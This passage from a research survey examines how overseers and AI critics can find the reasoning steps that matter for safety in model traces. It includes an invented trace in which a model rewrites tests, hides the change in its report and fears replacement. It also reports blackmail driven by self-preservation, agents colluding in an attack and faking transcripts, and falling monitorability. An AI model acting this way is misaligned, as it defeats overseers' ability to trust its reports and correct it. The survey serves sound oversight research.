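The critics did much better on incorrect responses than on correct ones, possibly because a mistake is often visible in the text, while a step that led to the solution may look like any other step.

Du and colleagues warn that the difference may be partly spurious, because the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the final answer. A critic can recognise a final answer by its form, without understanding how the model went wrong. Rescoring the critics without these steps would show how much of the difference comes from final answers.

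The pattern also depends on which outcome is measured. When Du and colleagues measured each step's effect on the probability of a correct answer, the critics did at least as well, relative to chance, on correct responses as on incorrect ones. So their results don't show that failures are generally easier to explain from the text than successes.

### Rewarding steps and skimming traces

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a model's reasoning so that training can reward good steps as well as good answers. Like the judges above, it reads the text of each step. If it is meant to check whether a step is correct, we can't infer much from these results about how well it works, because a correct step can have an advantage of zero.

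The results are more worrying if a developer wants to reward steps that made success more likely. In identifying those steps, the critics had a PR-AUC between 0.028 and 0.092 on the main set, against a ceiling of 0.60. Of the untrained judges, only Qwen3.6-27B beat chance there. A developer who relied on such scores could reward steps that merely look decisive, and might train the model to write more of them.

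Training on rollouts helps, but how much depends on what the critic learns to predict and on the number of rollouts. The useful critics all learned to predict the probability of success at each point. One trained to predict the advantage directly scored 0.006, about the same as chance. Math-Shepherd, an earlier method that Du and colleagues discuss, uses only eight rollouts per step, so the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring steps can be as high as 0.25.

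Suppose a set of correct responses contains 10,000 steps, 200 of which were consequential. At the measured precision, a reviewer who reads the 50 steps that a critic ranks highest would find about 4 to 8 consequential ones, compared with one in a random 50. In a set of incorrect responses with the same counts, the reviewer would find about 28 to 30, although many of these might just state the final answer. In both cases, the reviewer would miss most of the 200 consequential steps.

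Du and colleagues didn't ask people to find consequential steps, so their study doesn't show whether a careful human reader would do better. Still, skimming for phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" is risky, as the two similar self-checks in the geometry trace showed.

### Displays that help readers

Another way to help readers is to change how the reasoning is displayed. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 204 people. Participants answered a question, read an AI-written rationale that sometimes supported a wrong answer, and could then change their answer. Some saw the rationale as a graph of premises and conclusions, and others saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points.

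On verbal logic questions, people who saw graphs accepted wrong answers 14.4 percentage points less often and corrected them 12.7 points more often. The benefit appeared only on the hard questions and mostly among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. On visual pattern puzzles, the graphs made people correct wrong answers 23.3 points less often.

People were more satisfied with the format that helped them less, which was text for the logic questions and graphs for the puzzles. Good user ratings are therefore poor evidence that a display works. The rationales lacked the false starts and changes of plan that make real traces hard to follow, because GPT-5.4 wrote each one to support an answer the researchers had chosen.

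In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check short solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions, all in the same format, and nine of them contained a planted error.

| Format | Correctly judged the solution right or wrong | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
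| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text, shown step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is weak evidence, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Finding the wrong step is a better test, and the interactive formats helped there too. But the differences between the three interactive formats were not statistically significant on the first measure, so the benefit may not have come from the graph itself. All three also included a problem summary and colour-coded quantities, which the plain text lacked. The statistics also need checking, because Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same overall test result for both measures and for response time.

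These solutions had only four to seven steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a display for much longer traces. It links each step to its premises, marks possible errors, and lets the reader filter steps by PageRank. Sixteen people who tried it gave it high ratings, including 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Chen and colleagues say it works better than plain text, but no participants did the same tasks with plain text, so the study can't show this.

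Some of the display's signals could also mislead readers. Its error detector found about 80% of the errors human annotators had marked, but only about 31% of its flags were correct. In one trace about baseball statistics, a section with a high PageRank had no connection to the final answer. Several participants found the display hard to read when a step had many links, and one said it became impossible to tell which steps the links joined.

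*ReTrace* (2025) presents another interactive display for reasoning traces, and reports that users did better with it than with the raw text on almost all of the evaluation questions and found the work easier. However, understanding a trace more easily doesn't necessarily help someone find its load-bearing steps. Wang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all tested whether people could spot bad reasoning, but the step that contains an error may not be the one that changed the answer.

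A display for finding load-bearing steps could include information that the text lacks. For example, next to the trace it could plot the probability of the final answer after each step, estimated from rollouts. The reader could then go straight to the steps where the probability jumps and read the text to work out why.

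## Comparing importance measures with judgments of what matters for safety

The tests of readers and AI judges measured whether they could find the steps that changed what the model wrote. An overseer looking for bad intent needs a different test, one that starts with the passages a careful reader would want to see and checks whether a ranking by centrality, attention or causal effect would have put them near the top. Sentence 7 of the supplier trace, the plan to leave out the director's shareholding, shows how such a ranking could fail, but not how often this happens in real traces.

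### How to run the comparison

The analyst needs a set of traces, at least two readers, and the measures under test:

1. Collect traces like those the overseer will have to read, including some that ended harmlessly.
2. Have each reader mark the safety-relevant passages without seeing any scores.
3. Score every sentence with each measure and rank the sentences.
4. Set a reading budget, such as 10% of the trace's words, and take sentences from the top of each ranking until they fill it.
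5. Calculate recall, the share of marked passages that the overseer would read.

If $L$ is the set of marked passages and $T_B$ is the set of sentences that fit within budget $B$, then

$$\text{recall}(B)=\frac{|T_B\cap L|}{|L|}$$

The readers shouldn't see the scores, because knowing that a sentence had a large effect may make it look more sinister. Counting the budget in words prevents a measure from doing well just by selecting long sentences.

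Recall is hard to interpret without baselines. A random choice of 10% of the text finds about 10% of the marked passages. Reading only the first or last 10% may do better, because harmful plans could cluster at one end of the trace. Some measures also favour early or late sentences, so a measure that does no better than these position baselines may only be selecting sentences by their position. To estimate a realistic maximum for recall, the analyst can check what share of one reader's passages another reader also marked.

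*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful template for the labelling. It sorts sentences into 16 types by their role in a model's move towards or away from harm, such as overriding an impulse to refuse, assuming the user has a good motive, or suggesting ways to avoid detection. Two groups of four trained annotators labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. The traces used to develop the labels seem to be the same 13, since the counts match, so annotators might agree less on new ones.

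Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled 56,931 sentences in 1,018 traces. This took about 34 million input tokens, roughly as many as an analyst would generate to resample one long trace. Kakkar and colleagues checked the overall mix of types against the mix in the human labels and found a close match. The mix could match even if the model had mislabelled many individual sentences, so an analyst should compare the model's labels with human labels sentence by sentence.

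Some labels depend on what the model does next. Kakkar and colleagues count "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" as a genuine warning if the model goes on to refuse, and as a hollow disclaimer if it goes on to help. A monitor reading the trace as the model writes it couldn't yet tell which it was. To test a ranking meant for live monitoring, the analyst should show readers only the text up to the sentence they are judging.

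About 69% of the sentences in HarmThoughts have harmful labels, because the traces come from models that were complying with harmful requests. With a 10% budget, even a perfect ranking would reach only about 15% of the harmful sentences. Such traces are useful for studying how harm develops, but not for testing whether a ranking would find one damaging admission among 144 sentences.

### A worked example

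In this invented trace, a client asks a model to make a billing program pass its automated tests. Readers marked sentences 6, 7 and 9. "Links" is the number of other sentences that each sentence takes information from or gives information to. Each effect is the change in the probability of an outcome when the model writes something different in place of the sentence.

| | Sentence | Marked | Links | Attention received | Effect on changing the tests | Effect on hiding the change |
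|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two of the program's 40 tests fail, and the client wants them all to pass tonight. | | 4 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | I'll read the failing tests before I look at the program. | | 0 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Both fail because the program rounds the tax on each line instead of on the total. | | 3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | A proper fix would mean changing eleven files. | | 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
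| 5 | There isn't time for that tonight. | | 3 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 6 | It's quicker to change the answers that the two tests expect. | Yes | 4 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 7 | If this goes badly, the client will switch to a newer model, and I don't want to be replaced. | Yes | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 8 | With the program's rounding, the expected answers become 41.07 and 112.50. | | 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
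| 9 | In my report I'll call this a rounding fix, since nobody will open the tests. | Yes | 1 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 10 | All 40 tests now pass. | | 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

To keep the example simple, the budget is three sentences instead of a number of words.

| Ranking | Sentences read | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 1, 6, and one of 3, 5 and 8 | 1/3 |
| Attention received | 1, 3, 8 | 0 |
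| Effect on changing the tests | 5, 6, 2 | 1/3 |
| Effect on hiding the change | 9, 6, 5 | 2/3 |
| First three sentences | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| Last three sentences | 8, 9, 10 | 1/3 |
| Three random sentences | | 0.30 on average |

Because the scores are invented, the table can't show which measure works best. It does show how much the choice of outcome matters, since the same causal measure finds twice as many marked sentences when the outcome is hiding the change rather than making it. Sentence 7 scores low on every measure, so none of these rankings would lead the overseer to it.

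One trace is far too few to test a measure. Three sentences chosen at random would include at least one of the three marked sentences 71% of the time, and at least two 18% of the time. Over 100 traces like this one, the average recall of random choices would usually fall between 0.25 and 0.35, so a measure with an average recall of 0.33 could not be distinguished from chance.

### Blackmail and self-preservation

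Literature searches in October 2026 turned up no study that ranks the same passages by graph centrality or attention and by safety judgment.

Macar and colleagues have data that would allow a first comparison of importance measures with safety judgments. They had GPT-4.1-mini label each sentence in their blackmail traces for whether it involved planning or carrying out something harmful, and for which earlier sentences it depended on. An analyst could compute centrality from the dependencies and compare it with the harm labels. But the same model assigned the dependencies and harm labels in one pass, so the comparison wouldn't be blind. The harm label also covers only harmful actions, so it might not apply to "My primary goal is survival", which an overseer would want to see.

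Their causal results come closer to answering the question. In the scenario, adapted from earlier work at Anthropic, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that the firm will wipe it at 5pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

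Statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats on counterfactual++ importance, which measures the effect of keeping an idea out of the rest of the trace, although they would alarm almost any reader. They also had the lowest resilience of any sentence type in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Inserting them into the traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. Planning sentences, such as one proposing to tell Kyle that his affair would be exposed, had higher importance scores, as did sentences that identified the affair as leverage.

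An overseer using a ranking by causal effect would therefore tend to see the threat and miss the stated motive. This result is more convincing because GPT-4.1-mini, which did the labelling, was instructed to put plans that stressed survival in the self-preservation category, so the category's low score isn't due to those plans being labelled as something else.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival statements are rationalisations. The statements might also just repeat information from the prompt. Deleting one leaves the emails about the wipe in place, and the prompt still tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The model could therefore act to protect itself without saying so. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the model is acting to preserve itself.

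The scores are also surprisingly low, well below the 0.01 nats that random variation alone can produce with 100 rollouts. Nearly all rollouts may have ended the same way at many of these sentences, which would leave little for any sentence to change.

### When no sentence stands out

Some influences that most concern an overseer may not depend on any one sentence. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option B, made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model choose the hinted wrong answer more often. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of the trace, and sampled 100 answers. They repeated this with longer and longer parts of the trace to see how much bias had built up by each point.

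The hinted answer became more common as the model received more of the trace, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint seems to bias many small choices about what to recall, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider. An overseer looking for a single lie may not find one. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had the hint, and a ranking of the sentences in a trace can't include reconsideration that the model never wrote.

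Du and colleagues found an even stronger effect when they kept the cue in the prompt. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts in which the online community had clearly judged that the author was in the wrong, and the cue suggested the opposite. The model agreed with the suggested answer 37% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it. The share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The trend was the same when the model hadn't already agreed with the cue.

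With the cue in place, the answer was often nearly certain before the reasoning began, so no step could add much. Even a sentence that openly mentions the cue can have no measurable effect, although it shows the overseer exactly what went wrong. The two experiments are compatible because Macar and colleagues removed the hint to measure the text's own influence, while Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt, where it could fix the answer without the text.

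In Macar and colleagues' study of job applicants, the influential sentences looked harmless. Qwen3-8B was given the same résumé under names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. Sentences that appeared more often for the Black woman than for the White man tended to make an interview more likely, which matches the direction of bias found in earlier research, but the correlation between a sentence's effect and how much more often it appeared was only 0.25.

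In a separate regression, the sentences in each trace accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these two groups, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés. The 77.5% may be too high because the regression doesn't separate sentences that cause a decision from those that only state it, such as "Therefore, the answer is no".

A reader of a single trace would have no reason to flag a remark that the applicant is overqualified. The remark matters to an overseer only if the model makes it more often about one group than another. To find this kind of bias, the overseer has to compare many traces.

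### Where unsafe reasoning begins

Another approach is to label the point at which a trace turns unsafe. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, use a stream classifier, which reads the trace as the model writes it and labels the text so far as safe or unsafe after every token. Two unsafe labels in a row flag the trace. The onset is then the earliest token with an unsafe label:

$$t^*=\min\{k: l_k=\text{unsafe}\}$$

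Zhang and colleagues cut the trace at that point and train the model to recover from there.

Requiring two consecutive unsafe labels to flag a trace protects against isolated false alarms, but the formula doesn't give the onset the same protection. If only tokens 3, 40 and 41 have unsafe labels, the trace is flagged because of tokens 40 and 41, but the formula puts the onset at token 3. The first token of the first consecutive pair, here token 40, is a better marker of where the unsafe passage starts.

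An onset isn't necessarily a load-bearing step. Zhang and colleagues interpret an unsafe label as a sign that continuing would probably lead to harm. Under that interpretation, the label indicates how probable harm is once the token is there, but not how much the token raised that probability. If the prompt had already made the model almost certain to comply, the probability would be as high just before the onset as just after it. Rollouts from both points could show how much the token changed it.

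*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) gives some evidence that early steps matter. Its method scores each step the model proposes, and if the score is too low, it rejects the step and adds a short safety phrase to steer what follows. Attack success rates dropped sharply within the first few interventions in every model tested. Phrases without explicit safety language, such as "Wait, think again", mostly failed. The benefit may therefore come more from the added phrase than from removing the unsafe step, so the result is better evidence about where to intervene than about which steps cause harm.

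Finer labels are also harder to automate. Kakkar and colleagues found that AI judges and probes did much worse when they had to tell specific harmful behaviours apart, though training on labelled examples helped considerably.

### Attention flow and monitorability

Attention between whole parts of a response has been compared with how well an overseer can monitor it, though not sentence by sentence. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two small models as they learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning. They added hints to the questions and had another model read the reasoning to detect when a hint had influenced the answer. Their main score is

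$$g\text{-mean}^2=\text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that detects 80% of the influenced answers and correctly clears 90% of the others scores $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

Xiong and colleagues then averaged attention over all heads and layers and compared it with monitorability at different stages of training. Attention from the answer to the reasoning was negatively correlated with monitorability, although one might expect a trace to be easier to monitor if the answer draws heavily on it. The strongest positive correlations were for attention to the prompt, both from the reasoning and from the answer.

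This may be partly because a model that attends more to the prompt has less attention left for its reasoning. The test also puts the hints in the prompt, which favours models that attend closely to it. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model scores well even though its answer depends little on its reasoning. When they changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it, the results agreed well with their main score for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the other model.

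The comparisons are also between versions of a model at different stages of training, so anything else that changed during training could have affected both attention and monitorability. The study therefore gives no reason to use attention to choose which sentences an overseer should read.

It also reports that versions with more predictable output tended to be easier to monitor. On one set of medical questions, the correlation between unpredictability and monitorability was about −0.82. If the final answers also become more uniform, resampling, a causal measure that relies on varied answers, could find fewer steps that matter even as the model becomes easier to monitor.

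### Passages that changed nothing

Traces contain a lot of text after the model has settled on its answer, which is a reason not to spend limited reading time on passages with no measured effect. Li, Yang and colleagues examined 314 traces containing steps where the internal probability of the answer barely moved, and the answer never changed during those steps. This is close to true by definition, since they chose the steps for their lack of change, but an overseer who skipped such text would still save time. The survival statements in the blackmail traces suggest another reason for caution, because an alarming sentence can distract a reader from the plan that led to the harm.

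But a sentence can be evidence about a model without affecting what the model did. Suppose that 1% of models tend to hide conflicts of interest. These models write something like sentence 7 of the supplier trace in 20% of their traces, while other models do so in 0.5%. Seeing one such sentence raises the probability that the model has this tendency from 1% to about 29%:

$$\frac{0.01\times0.20}{0.01\times0.20+0.99\times0.005}\approx0.29$$

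The probability that the model has the tendency depends on how often models without the tendency write the same thing, not on how much the sentence affects the answer. If models without the tendency write it in 10% of traces, the probability rises only to about 2%.

The blackmail study can't give that base rate because it analysed only traces that ended in blackmail. The prompt also invited the model to think about its ability to continue, so even a well-behaved model might write about survival. Counting survival statements in traces that ended harmlessly, and in traces from prompts without that invitation, would show how much weight they deserve.

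*Chain of Risk* (2026) describes real cases in which the reasoning and the answer were not equally harmful. In one, the model worked through unsafe details and then refused the request. A ranking of steps by their contribution to a harmful answer could miss those details because the final answer wasn't harmful, although anyone who could read the trace would have them. In another, the model treated a request as fictional game content and its reasoning looked fairly harmless, but the answer contained usable instructions for causing harm. If the fictional framing led to that answer, the load-bearing step would have seemed harmless to a reader.

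"There isn't time for that tonight" in the billing example is a similar case. Nobody would call it a sign of bad intent, but in the invented figures it had the largest effect on whether the model changed the tests, so a high causal score is a poor reason to suspect a step. A developer would want to know about this effect, because allowing more time might prevent the tampering. It wouldn't help an overseer decide whether to trust the model's report, for which sentence 9 is far more important.

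### How investigators chose what to read

Investigators had to make these choices on a much larger scale in the summer of 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 long transcripts with raw chains of thought. Reading the messages and files alone, at ten seconds each, would take about 194 person-hours, more than the three investigators had in total if they worked eight-hour days.

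The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". A classifier sorted the messages by purpose, such as asking for help or sharing ideas, and the investigators plotted how many of each kind the agents sent per hour, which showed when the agents' activity changed. METR merged two of the categories because the classifier was especially bad at telling them apart. Other analysts could do the same when labels overlap.

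The investigators also used random samples, which, unlike striking quotations, give an estimate of how common something is. Of 30 randomly chosen agent runs, nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent, though with a sample of that size the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Readers of the public report also see only some of the quotations, because OpenAI limited it to 30 excerpts from raw chains of thought, while METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100.

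These choices started from questions about what the agents had done, when, and with whom. Scoring each sentence's effect on a final answer would have done little to answer those questions. Sorting messages by purpose and drawing random samples met different needs, because a classifier can find many examples of a known behaviour but may miss a behaviour nobody thought to look for.

The record wasn't fully reliable. METR estimates that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Some messages and activity were missing from the data. OpenAI supplied a broader set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps in an earlier report. This shows why investigators should question how the material was selected before they rank what is in it.

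### When models write less down

All of these methods depend on models putting incriminating thoughts into words, which models may be doing less often. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it has seen no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this to suggest that the risk of evading monitors may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. But The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The card also gives Astra significantly lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

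A recall score could hide such a decline, because a trace with no marked passage makes the formula divide by zero and is left out of the comparison. Suppose two models each produced 100 traces with known misconduct, and 80 of the older model's traces contain one incriminating passage each, but only 40 of the newer model's do. A ranking that puts 75% of each model's passages within the reading budget has the same recall for both, but it would reveal the misconduct in 60 of the older model's traces and only 30 of the newer one's.

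An analyst should therefore report recall alongside the share of misconduct cases in which the trace contains any evidence of the misconduct. To know which cases involved misconduct, the analyst needs evidence from outside the trace, such as records of the model's actions that the model can't alter.
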